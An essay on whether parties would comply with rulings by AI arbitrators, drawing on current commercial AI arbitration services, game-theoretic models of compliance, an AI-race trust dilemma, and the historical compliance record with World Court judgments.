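# Would anyone comply with the rulings of an AI arbitrator?

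## What an AI arbitrator is and what complying with it would mean

An AI arbitrator is an AI system that decides a dispute the parties have agreed to submit to it. It may decide alone, or a human may review and sign its decision. Arbitration is an old practice in which two sides who cannot settle a dispute choose someone to judge it and promise beforehand to accept the result. Companies arbitrate over contracts, and states have arbitrated over borders, debts and the treatment of foreign investors. Since 2025, two American organisations have offered arbitration in which an AI does much or all of the judging. Some writers would like AI systems to judge far larger disputes, among governments or among the companies that build advanced AI.

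An AI arbitrator is attractive because it can read thousands of pages overnight, costs little to run and has no nationality. Sceptics usually ask whether it would judge well, for instance whether it could tell an honest witness from a liar. Whether anyone would comply with its rulings is a separate question. A ruling can be correct, well reasoned and quick, and still settle nothing if the loser ignores it. The winner has then spent time and money without getting what it asked for. When the loser is a building contractor who owes a modest sum, a court will usually collect the debt. When the loser is a government that holds a strip of territory, or a powerful state that has trained an AI model it promised not to train, there may be nobody able to enforce the ruling, however well the arbitrator judges.

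### Judging, binding and obeying

A mediator helps the two sides talk and may suggest terms, but either side can refuse them. An arbitrator has the power to decide the dispute, once the parties agree on who will judge, on which questions and under what rules. At least one party will probably get a result it did not want. A standing court exists before the dispute does, with its own procedure and with judges the parties mostly did not pick. Inside a country, such a court can judge a defendant who has not consented. International courts generally need a state's consent to jurisdiction, meaning its agreement, given in advance or for one case, that the court may judge it. An AI that judged between states would need the same consent, whether its founders called it a court or an arbitrator.

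"Ruling" here means any decision meant to bind the parties, whether a court's judgment, a panel's report or an arbitrator's award, which is the final decision in an arbitration. AI can be involved in an award in two ways. In an AI-drafted award, an AI writes the reasoning, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the award. In an AI-made award, an AI decides the case without a human decision-maker. Advertisements for "AI arbitration" often don't distinguish between the two, but a losing party may well treat them differently.

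A ruling is legally binding when the loser has a legal duty to carry it out. That duty does not guarantee that the loser will actually pay the money or withdraw the soldiers. Parties also often adopt a mediator's suggestions, even though they have no legal duty to do so.

Compliance means doing what a ruling orders, while enforcement means steps that someone other than the loser takes to make the ruling effective. Suppose an arbitrator orders a contractor to pay a subcontractor $60,000. If the contractor transfers the money, it has complied. If the subcontractor has to go to court, and the court takes the money from the contractor's bank account, the award has been enforced. That enforcement depends on the state's power over the bank. Many losing parties comply because they expect the award to be enforced if they don't.

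Complying with a ruling is different from complying with the treaty or contract behind it. For example, two states might agree to cap the computing power either may use to train an AI model, and name a tribunal to hear complaints. If one state trains a model above the cap and deletes it when the tribunal orders it to, that state has complied with the ruling even though it broke the treaty. A state might also sincerely believe it stayed under the cap, lose because the tribunal counts computing power differently, and refuse to delete its model. It would then have defied the ruling while believing it had kept the treaty.

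This matters for reading the historical record because tribunals hear an unrepresentative sample of disputes. The parties' failure to settle suggests a hard case, but their acceptance of a judge suggests that both could live with losing. A high rate of compliance in such cases may owe as much to the parties' willingness to be judged as to anything the tribunal did. The content of the order also matters. A state will comply fully with an order to do what it already intended, but the order will have changed nothing. And anyone can check whether a sum of money has arrived, while it is much harder to check that no copy of a model survives.

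### The American Arbitration Association's system

The most developed working example is the "AI Arbitrator" of the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit founded in 1926 that has administered more than eight million arbitrations, mediations and other cases. The association launched it on 3 November 2025. According to the launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system at first took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), called it the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had used to generate awards. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Mayer Brown noted that restricting it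 to documents excludes any case that depends on whether to believe a witness.

Both parties must opt in to the procedure, either through a clause in their contract or after the dispute has arisen. If one declines, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the next steps. Each party submits a position statement with its claims, arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises this material, and the parties confirm or correct the summary. The AI then produces a broader account of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties comment on this account, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

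From this point on, the parties do not see what the AI produces. It summarizes the key issues, and the human arbitrator edits the summaries. It then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, it drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes that seem necessary, then signs and issues the award. Because the parties receive only the signed award, the loser cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the AI's reasoning or left it unchanged.

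Losing parties often feel, as Mayer Brown put it, that the judge never properly understood their evidence or arguments. A party that has approved the summary of its case has one fewer excuse for rejecting the result. Losing parties may therefore comply somewhat more willingly, though nobody has yet tested this with real ones.

The American Arbitration Association insists that a person decides. In a June 2026 statement, *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, it described the human role as central and held the human arbitrator responsible for the final award. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), quoted a video in which the association conceded that "No one is going to trust an AI arbitrator" that returns an answer two seconds after someone presses a button. In the terms defined above, the system produces AI-drafted awards, so even perfect compliance with them would be compliance with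 human arbitrators who had highly capable AI assistance.

The savings figures come from the association itself. It advertises costs 35 to 45% lower and a resolution 20 to 25% faster than in comparable cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), however, reports the association's figures as a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40 to 50%. The American Arbitration Association (2025) had also printed "35%+" on a promotional sheet dated 8 October 2025, almost four weeks before the system opened. The numbers must therefore have begun as projections or test results, not measurements of disputes the system had resolved, though they may prove accurate.

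Quinn Emanuel reported that the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. That same month, Simson (2026) found in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that lawyers were enthusiastic about the tool, but many were reluctant to be the first to use it. It was meant for low-value disputes about building work, and a human was guaranteed to sign each award. If parties hesitate under those conditions, then when the stakes are higher, it may be harder to get them to agree to an AI arbitrator than to comply with its rulings.

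By December 2026 the association had nevertheless expanded the service to commercial as well as construction cases, though still only for two-party disputes decided on documents alone. It had also told Bloomberg Government that it expected to take consumer and employment disputes eventually. There appears to be no public count of the awards issued since March 2026, or public record of whether the losing parties paid. The leading AI system in arbitration therefore provides no evidence yet on whether parties comply.

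In March 2026 the association also released the Resolution Simulator, a companion product that it says applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The decision is not binding. A party can use it to learn roughly how it would fare and then settle, which ends the dispute without a ruling to obey.

### Arbitrus.ai and the fully automated award

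Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up founded by a Harvard law student, a computer scientist and a partner at a law firm, launched Arbitrus.ai in February 2025. The company promoted it as the first true AI judge and said it could fully replace human arbitrators, according to *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025), an episode of LawNext's podcast on legal technology. It promised to decide cases within 72 hours and cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000.

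An earlier report, LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025), described how the system works. Several machine-learning models vote on the basic outcome, a large language model works out the legal reasoning, and another AI program checks the response. Fees rise with the size of the claim. A commercial dispute under $75,000 costs $5,000 in all, while a claim above $500,000 costs $10,000 plus 1% of its value, with a cap on the percentage charge. A $5 million claim would cost $60,000, not the flat $10,000 given in the founders' publicity.

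The evidence for Judge.ai's quality comes from the people selling it. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) ran the system on 100 hypothetical disputes. They reported no invented material, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources, and concluded that it already performs as well as human arbitrators. Because the disputes were hypothetical, nobody had to comply with a ruling, so the test could not show whether anyone would.

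A "fully automated" arbitrator may still involve human review. Under its published rules, Fortuna Arbitration (2025) may use AI to "render and draft decisions", but it reserves the right to have employees review the AI's work before the parties see it. LawNext reported that humans would review the output at least in the initial phase. A party that signs up therefore agrees to accept an AI-made award, but may receive one that an employee has reviewed.

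In its rules, Fortuna Arbitration asks customers to put a clause in their contracts that lets a court enter judgment on the award, and to give up in advance any argument that the use of AI was unconscionable. So the company expects losers to pay for the usual reason, that a court can make them. The founders' larger ambition is an "Arbitration State", in which Gandall and colleagues predict that private automated judging will gradually outcompete the public courts and make central government less relevant. But their product still needs a public court when a loser refuses to pay. It is uncertain whether courts would enforce an award that no human signed. One law professor told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether such an award is enforceable under American law, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because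 the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

Fortuna also sells forecasts of its own rulings. Before a case begins, a party can pay to learn how Arbitrus.ai would probably decide it, expressed as a probability such as an 80% chance of winning. The rules forbid further queries once the case has been filed. Selling private predictions to one side would end a human arbitrator's career, but for a machine it is a small extension of the service. If the forecasts are accurate, they should reduce the number of easy cases that reach a ruling, because a party that expects to lose has reason to settle. The remaining rulings would then disproportionately involve parties who distrusted the forecast or had some other motive for not settling, and those parties are the least likely to comply willingly if they lose.

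### Proposals for larger disputes

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI, published a more ambitious sketch in 2026. It argues that people forgo many useful deals because a later dispute would cost too much to resolve. It proposes an arbitration service that could be built into contracts, online platforms and marketplaces, with parties opting in through standard clauses. An AI adjudicator with a reputation for neutrality that outsiders could verify would take evidence from each side over private channels and investigate further where the accounts conflicted. Humans would hear appeals, which Forethought expects to be rare, and a sample of cases would be audited regularly. Forethought presents this as a direction for work and acknowledges that large technical problems remain.

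Forethought's answer on compliance differs from Fortuna's. Where possible, the adjudicator would carry out the remedy itself, for example by releasing money that both sides had placed in escrow, an account neither controls alone. Lawyers and engineers call this a self-executing remedy, one that takes effect without any further action by the loser. The remedy then depends on whether the parties will hand over enough beforehand, rather than on whether the loser will obey. A seller on a marketplace can leave a deposit, but it is less clear what a government would leave or who would hold it.

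Forethought argues for better coordination tools partly because it worries that competition pushes AI developers to race ahead when all of them might prefer to be careful. It also says that the difficulty of monitoring prevents some international agreements. To address this difficulty, it suggests an AI auditor that inspects one side's confidential data and reports to the other whether that side has kept its promises. The auditor would establish facts but not issue orders, so two rival states could use one and still leave every ruling to human judges, or have no rulings at all.

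Detailed public designs for an AI judge between states, or between rival AI developers, are hard to find, and there is no public record of any state submitting a dispute to an AI arbitrator. People who raise the possibility are therefore extrapolating from commercial arbitration, which differs considerably. The American Arbitration Association has postponed multi-party and cross-border cases to later phases of development, and disputes between states are always cross-border and often involve more than two states. Many would also depend on facts that one side has strong reasons to hide, whereas a documents-only construction case starts from a file that both parties have supplied.

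Commercial systems also have two advantages that a system for states would lack. A court can enforce a construction award by taking money from the loser's bank account, and the two companies usually have no reason to suspect that the arbitrator's manufacturer wants one of them to win. Rival governments would suspect this from the start, and a routine update could unsettle them even if the manufacturer were honest. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes two successive versions of one model that decided 11 of 99 identical disputes differently, with ten of the changes favouring the same kind of party.

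## Why a losing party would obey: the incentives worked through

Governments often carry out rulings that go against them, even though courts can rarely seize what they owe. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, counted 29 rulings by the World Court and its predecessor and found that both sides complied with 25 of them without returning to court. The losers must have had some reason to comply other than fear of seizure.

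### The cost of defying a ruling

Take a loser that cares only about its own costs and benefits. Complying costs it something now, such as money, land or a model it has to delete. Defying may cost it something later. It complies when

c ≤ qS + δB/(1−δ)

Here c is the one-off cost of doing what the ruling orders. S is the size of the sanction for defiance and q is the chance that it is imposed, so qS is the expected sanction. B is the value per period of the cooperation that defiance would end, such as trade or future contracts. The weight on the future, δ, lies between 0 and 1, so a benefit of 1 next period is worth δ today. If the cooperation would otherwise have continued indefinitely, a loser who defies the ruling gives up δB for the next period, δ²B for the one after, and so on, which adds up to δB/(1−δ).

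Suppose that complying costs 30, the cooperation is worth 5 a year, and nobody can impose a sanction, so qS is zero. A loser with δ = 0.9 values the cooperation at 0.9 × 5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 and complies. A loser with δ = 0.8 values it at only 20 and defies. Compliance is worthwhile only when δ is above about 0.86. Of two governments in otherwise identical positions, one may therefore comply while the other defies because it expects to be out of office in a year. The loser with δ = 0.8 would need to face an expected sanction of at least 10 to comply, such as a one-in-four chance of losing 40.

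This calculation assumes that the other side would end cooperation for good. If it would resume cooperating after a while, the loser has less reason to comply. With δ = 0.9, a ten-year break reduces the loser's payoff by 29.3, slightly too little to make it comply, while an eleven-year break reduces it by 30.9, which is enough. A partner that also profits from the cooperation will seldom suspend it for eleven years.

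The timing of the loss matters too. Suppose the ruling takes away a fishing ground worth 3 a year, starting now. With δ = 0.9, this loss is worth 30, as before. With δ = 0.8, it is worth only 15, less than the 20 that cooperation is worth, so the impatient government now complies. It keeps complying because it faces the same comparison every year. An arbitrator who can choose between a lump sum and instalments may therefore be able to secure compliance without changing who wins.

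### Rulings that need no enforcement

In many disputes, both sides fear a clash more than losing. McAdams built a theory of legal compliance on such disputes in *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), and he and Tom Ginsburg later applied it to international courts. The theory uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome each side expects the other to act on, which makes acting on it the best choice for both. Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had made no arrangement. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

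A dispute is harder to resolve than a missed meeting because the two sides want different outcomes. Suppose A and B both claim a piece of land, and each can hold firm or yield. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | −5, −5 | 10, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If A expects B to hold firm, A should yield and get 0 rather than −5; if A expects B to yield, A should hold firm and get 10 rather than 5. The same goes for B. The game, known as Hawk–Dove or Chicken, therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which A holds firm and B yields, and the reverse. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could gain by changing course alone.

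Suppose an arbitrator with no means of enforcement announces that the land belongs to A. If each side expects the other to act on the ruling, B expects A to hold firm and so yields to avoid the −5, while A expects B to yield and so holds firm. Even if B thinks the ruling is absurd, B does best by obeying it as long as B believes the chance that A will hold firm is above one half.

The compliance condition gives the same answer, with A as the enforcer. If A would have yielded, B gives up 5 by yielding too, so c = 5. If A holds firm, defiance leaves B 5 worse off than yielding instead of 5 better off, a swing of 10, so S = 10. B therefore complies when 5 ≤ 10q, that is, when q, the chance that A will hold firm, is at least one half. The ruling raises q without changing c or S.

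Without a ruling, neither side may be able to predict what the other will do. The game's third equilibrium, a mixed one, describes this case. Each side holds firm at random half the time, so they clash in a quarter of cases, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5. If the arbitrator instead rules by tossing a fair coin and both sides obey, they never clash, and each gets 10 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 5. Two rivals could double their expected payoff by agreeing beforehand to obey the arbitrator, even if it knows nothing about their dispute.

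Once the coin has landed, however, the loser faces a payoff of 0 and would prefer to return to the uncertainty, which was worth 2.5. It obeys the ruling only because it believes the winner will hold firm. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested whether real people yield at this point. They had 95 undergraduates play the game above for money, with each unit of payoff worth 20 cents. Each student played about nine rounds, each against a new, anonymous opponent.

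In sessions where players received no message, 51% of their choices matched the move a message would have recommended, about what chance would produce. In other sessions, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone to pick one of the two stable outcomes, and players made the indicated move 65% of the time. They followed recommendations from a fellow student picked by lot 74% of the time, and from a student who had done best in a quiz 76% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of student was too small to be meaningful, and only the quiz winner's recommendations were followed clearly more often than the spinner's.

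The spinner is the closest thing in this experiment to a machine judge, though a much worse one than any AI, since everyone could see that it was random. It still raised compliance by 14 percentage points. It also affected the players' sense of fairness, as they resented an opponent who held firm against its message much more than one who held firm in line with it. But a third of the moves went against the spinner. A clash also cost each player just one dollar, so the percentages are no guide to how often a government would give up territory.

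McAdams gives the example of medieval Iceland, which had working courts for several hundred years but no police or sheriffs to enforce their judgments. A winner whose opponent ignored the court had to gather his relatives and use force. The judgment made this easier, because the winner's allies were more willing to join him and the loser's allies had an excuse to stay at home. A ruling can therefore create expectations among bystanders as well as between the parties, and a loser without allies is less likely to win a fight.

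People also seem less willing to obey an arbitrator that always favours the same side. McAdams describes an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which pairs of players could divide their winnings 7–3, 5–5 or 3–7. When the arbiter recommended the same unequal split for six games in a row, more than half the players ignored it and divided equally. When the arbiter alternated between the two unequal splits, all the players eventually followed its recommendations. Parties that expect to meet in many disputes may therefore accept a loss more easily than parties with only one.

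The ruling loses its force, however, if a clash gives each side 2 instead of −5. If A holds firm, B now gets 2 by holding firm and 0 by yielding. If A yields, B gets 10 by holding firm and 5 by yielding. B should hold firm whatever it expects A to do, so a ruling that only changes B's expectations won't change its choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides hold firm and get 2 each, although both would get 5 if both yielded. Economists often describe tariffs, pollution and arms races in these terms. In such cases, a party has reason to comply only if defying the ruling would bring a sanction or the loss of future cooperation. A ruling can still help indirectly when the same parties deal with each other for years, because they can only punish a cheat together if they agree on who cheated, and a public ruling gives them a common answer.

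### How much a loser will accept

There is a limit to what a losing party will accept, even if it dreads a fight. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* begins with the puzzle that wars are costly yet keep happening. Because fighting destroys value, there should usually be some division of the prize that both sides prefer to a fight. Political scientists call the set of such divisions the bargaining range.

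Suppose that the disputed territory is worth 100, that A would win a fight 60% of the time, and that each side would suffer losses worth 10 in a fight, whoever won. A fight is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will defy any ruling that gives it less than 50, and B will defy any ruling that gives A more than 70, because that leaves B less than 30. Only rulings that give A between 50 and 70 leave both sides better off obeying. The width of this range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so the arbitrator has less room when a war would do less damage.

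Inside the range, the arbitrator has real power because both sides would rather accept 52 or 68 than fight over the difference. Schelling made the same point about the white line down the middle of a road, which can be somewhat off-center before the drivers it disadvantages find it worth ignoring. Outside the range, a ruling's legal merit is not enough to make the losing party comply. If B has a perfect legal title to the whole territory, the correct ruling gives A nothing, but A can expect 50 from a fight. Human arbitrators may sometimes reduce an award to what the parties will accept. An AI built to apply the law exactly would not, so its more accurate rulings might meet more defiance.

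If a fight would also end cooperation worth 20 to each side, the range widens, because A will accept as little as 30 and B will let A have as much as 90. Trade and alliances thus give an arbitrator more freedom. A shift in military power moves the whole range. If A's chance of winning rises from 60 to 80% while the case is pending, the range becomes 70 to 90, and A will defy an award of 60 that both sides would have accepted at the start. An AI arbitrator's speed would matter most in such disputes, where a slow ruling may arrive after the balance of power has changed.

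The range can also vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose A thinks it would win 75% of the time, while B thinks A would win only 50% of the time. A then insists on at least 65, and B will concede no more than 60. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* treats a ruling partly as a signal that can resolve conflicts arising from ambiguous facts, so an arbitrator whom both sides believed might bring their views closer together. But tribunals rule on questions such as who owns an island or who broke a treaty, not on who would win a war.

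### Competing accounts of why states comply

The compliance condition treats defiance as a calculation. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought this a poor description of how governments usually behave. They held that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties in general, and asked how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed instead to assume that states generally tend to comply. Officials have little time, and following an existing rule spares them from weighing every decision afresh. Ministries run on procedures, and an official who recommends open violation has to do a lot of persuading. On this view, breaches come mostly from unclear treaties, from governments that lack the money or staff to do what they promised, and from social or economic changes beyond their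 control. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred clearer rules, practical help and better ways of settling disputes to sanctions, which they considered costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

A ruling can clear up an ambiguous treaty, and a government that had honestly misread its obligations may then comply, but a ruling can't give a bankrupt government the money to pay. Chayes and Chayes also argued that states keep treaties because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests. That reason applies poorly to rulings, because the loser agreed to the arbitrator but did not negotiate the result.

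*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) adds reputation to this calculation. A government with a good record gets better terms in later negotiations because others believe its promises, so it will give up something today to protect that record. Its reputation changes only when its behaviour surprises others. Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, since it would never have invaded. A country in a civil war can neglect an environmental treaty without harming its reputation, because everyone foresaw the neglect.

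In Guzman's model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as its loss from complying, c, stays below some level X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y. Above X they expect every state to defy, so defiance does not damage a state's reputation. B in the compliance condition therefore depends partly on c. As c grows, defiance becomes less surprising and the reputational part of B shrinks, so reputation gives states the least incentive to obey the rulings that are hardest to comply with.

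*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement has played little part, but draws a harsher conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly sign ones that demand little. The paper compares them to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music.

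Downs and colleagues illustrated this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty. Each country values a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. As the tariff cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5%, each country has to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. Any deeper treaty would collapse, because the gain from cheating would exceed the loss from any retaliation.

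For large disputes, Downs and colleagues have the better argument. On any of these accounts, a losing party will probably comply with a ruling that requires little of it, so a long record of such rulings cannot show what would happen when c is large. But some demanding rulings may be effective only if enforced, and nobody may be willing to enforce them. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, and retaliation can set off more retaliation, as Chayes and Chayes warned.

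### Would an AI race need much enforcement?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an obligation on the United States and China not to race to build superintelligence would need hardly any enforcement, even though it looks like a major sacrifice. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper accepts two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that, under these assumptions, racing would be dangerous for the country that did it. A rival that expected to end up at the winner's mercy would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's army would also be a mortal threat to its own developers if they lost control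 of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's political order.

If these dangers are great enough, each government would rather see both abstain than race and win. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their description, are 10 each if both abstain and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each government therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If p is the chance that the rival abstains, abstaining is at least as good as racing when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/9. On these numbers, a government should abstain even if it sees only a 12% chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that fear of conflict might be enough enforcement.

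This argument makes c negative in the compliance condition. A government ordered to stop would gain 8 by stopping, as long as its rival abstained too, so it would need no sanction or threat of lost trade to comply. The arbitrator would only have to convince each side that the other was abstaining.

All of this depends on the payoff a lone racer expects. If that payoff rises from 2 to 12, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. A government might well put it that high if it believed it could control the system and finish before its rival reacted. Katzke and Futerman themselves acknowledge that no realistic commitment between states could change the order of the payoffs when survival is at stake. So if they are wrong and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, no available sanction is likely to keep the treaty in force.

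Another of their examples implies a threshold much higher than one ninth. An American government is close to building superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. If these are the only dangers it considers, it would abstain only if it were at least 90% sure that China would abstain. Better control techniques would raise the threshold further. A government that was 99% sure of controlling its own system would want to be 99% sure that its rival would abstain. Progress in AI safety could therefore make mutual restraint harder to maintain, unless the risks of war and domestic tyranny were enough to deter both governments.

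An arbitrator would also enter such a dispute when one side already suspected the other of cheating. A ruling that confirmed the suspicion would lower p, the winner's confidence that its rival was abstaining. Unless the loser then shut its project down quickly and visibly, the ruling could start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Which terms depend on the arbitrator

The weight the loser places on the future, δ, would not change if a machine replaced a human arbitrator. What the loser gives up by complying, c, would also stay mostly the same. A state that hands over an island loses the same territory whoever orders it, although a deposit paid before the ruling can leave the loser with less still to do. The size of the sanction, S, depends on what other people can seize or withhold.

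The chance of a sanction, q, does depend on who the arbitrator is, because courts, allies and the winner have to treat the ruling as a reason to act. B also depends on this, because onlookers have to see defiance as a broken promise. Guzman accepts that a state may have separate reputations in separate fields, such as a good one in trade and a bad one on the environment. A government that defied an AI might likewise keep its reputation for obeying human courts. If everyone expected losers to ignore AI arbitrators, ignoring one would not hurt a loser's reputation, so the expectation would sustain itself. An expectation that losers would obey would also sustain itself, which makes the first few prominent cases unusually important.

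Accuracy matters mainly before the ruling, when parties decide whether to consent to jurisdiction. Guzman shows in *The Cost of Credibility* that states would use dispute-resolution clauses more often if tribunals were more accurate, so they might consent more readily to a reliable AI. Once the AI has ruled, its focal effect needs only shared expectations, which a machine can create if a spinner can. A loser that doubts the machine's neutrality still has reason to comply if it expects the winner to hold firm, though widespread doubts would weaken that expectation.

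A machine's ruling would still have to stand out from every other opinion about the case. McAdams imagines a society choosing between three systems of measurement, each already widely endorsed. One more endorsement makes no difference unless it comes from a source as distinctive as the government. Human tribunals are distinctive partly because they are few and slow, whereas a loser could cheaply put the same case to another AI model and publish a favourable answer within the hour. Even another version of the same model might give a different answer, as the Wolters Kluwer comparison showed. Parties that wanted an AI's ruling to be their focal point would have to name the system, the version and the number of runs before the case began, and agree to disregard every other output.

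## Rulings with no one to enforce them: the World Court and border arbitrations

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, often called the World Court, judges disputes between states and has no police or bailiffs. It opened in 1946 as the main court of the United Nations. Governments have lost territory, fishing grounds and large sums of money there. Their responses are the best available evidence on whether states obey a judge with little power to enforce its rulings.

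### How the Court gets a case

All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Court's statute, but the Court can judge a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction. A state can give this consent by filing a declaration that accepts the Court's authority over legal disputes with any other state that has filed one. Seventy-four states have done so, according to Garay, Hathaway and Zhang's *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2025). A state can also join one of the hundreds of treaties with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court, or sign a special agreement with its opponent to submit a particular dispute.

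When a state consents in advance, through a declaration or a treaty clause, its government may have to defend a case decades later that it would never have agreed to. Most cases rest on this kind of consent. Of the 105 cases that states had filed by December 2004, 75 relied on advance consent, 19 rested on a special agreement, and 11 named no basis for jurisdiction, according to Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*. But states often attach broad exceptions to their advance consent. The Philippines, for example, excluded any dispute that it considered essentially a domestic matter.

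Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the loser does not comply, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, which may recommend or order measures "if it deems necessary". Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never used this power to enforce a judgment. Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a measure against itself or an ally. Sebutinde, a judge of the Court, describes compliance as a voluntary act by sovereign states and enforcement as a political process. In the compliance condition, the chance q of a sanction from the Council is therefore close to zero.

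### How often losers comply

Constanze Schulte, who studied the Court's judgments from 1946 to 2003, found only four cases of open and wilful defiance. Albania refused to pay Britain for warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. Iceland kept foreign trawlers out of waters where the Court had said they could fish. Iran went on holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran, and the United States ignored a judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Even in these cases, Schulte noted, the loser later complied in part, or changes in law or politics made the judgment matter less. Iceland, for instance, soon claimed a 200-nautical-mile zone, which other states came to accept.

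Full compliance is a stricter test than the absence of open defiance. Garay and colleagues cite Colter Paulson's finding that states fully complied with about 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987, but only 60% from 1987 to 2004. The later period contains just 14 judgments, so about three cases account for the whole decline. Compliance also improved in two of the cases that had fallen short after Paulson wrote. El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border in 2006, and Nigeria withdrew from the Bakassi peninsula. Counting both as full compliance would raise the later figure to between 70 and 80%.

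Paulson's method could also overstate compliance. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson 2004) counts a judgment as obeyed if there is little information and nobody has complained in public. A winning state may keep quiet because it got what it wanted or because it has given up.

The most favourable figures are Mitchell and Hensel's. Of the 29 territorial, river and maritime rulings they examined, both sides carried out 25 without returning to court and complied with three more after a further case. The only failure was a 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube, which required Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate. The two countries were still negotiating ten years later. But Mitchell and Hensel's table counts a ruling as obeyed if both sides eventually accept and implement it, and covers only claims to territory, rivers or the sea.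 That scope excludes three of the four cases of defiance that Schulte found, and the table lists the fourth, Iceland's, as compliance.

Other estimates fall between these extremes. Joan Donoghue, then a judge of the Court, said in 2014 that states had complied with perhaps three-quarters of its judgments, depending on how one classified them. Llamzon found that almost all decisions since the Nicaragua case had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance".

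The latest results show weaker compliance. Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, reviewed 20 final judgments from about a decade. Five ordered nothing. Of the 13 others that Webb classified, the losing states complied fully with five (38%), partly with four and not at all with four. They therefore complied at least partly with 69%. Uganda paid the first of five yearly instalments of $65 million to the Democratic Republic of the Congo within weeks of the due date. Kenya rejected a 2021 judgment on its sea border with Somalia. But some of the judgments were very recent, so governments that had not complied may still do so.

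Webb found a much better record under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets states take maritime disputes to a standing tribunal in Hamburg or to arbitrators. Losers appear to have complied in all but one of the 15 cases that reached a final judgment, usually quickly. Even Russia, which refused to take part in a case about its seizure of a Greenpeace ship, settled with the Netherlands two years after arbitrators ordered it to pay €5.4 million. Webb suggests that compliance may be higher because these disputes are often technical and limited to a single issue.

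### Orders made in the middle of a war

States comply much less often with provisional measures, the binding orders the Court makes while a case is pending. The lawyer Matei Alexianu estimated in 2023 that states complied with around 50% of them and that the rate was falling as the Court took on more contentious cases. Demand for these orders has nevertheless grown. Garay and colleagues count eight between August 2023 and July 2024, compared with ten in the Court's first 50 years.

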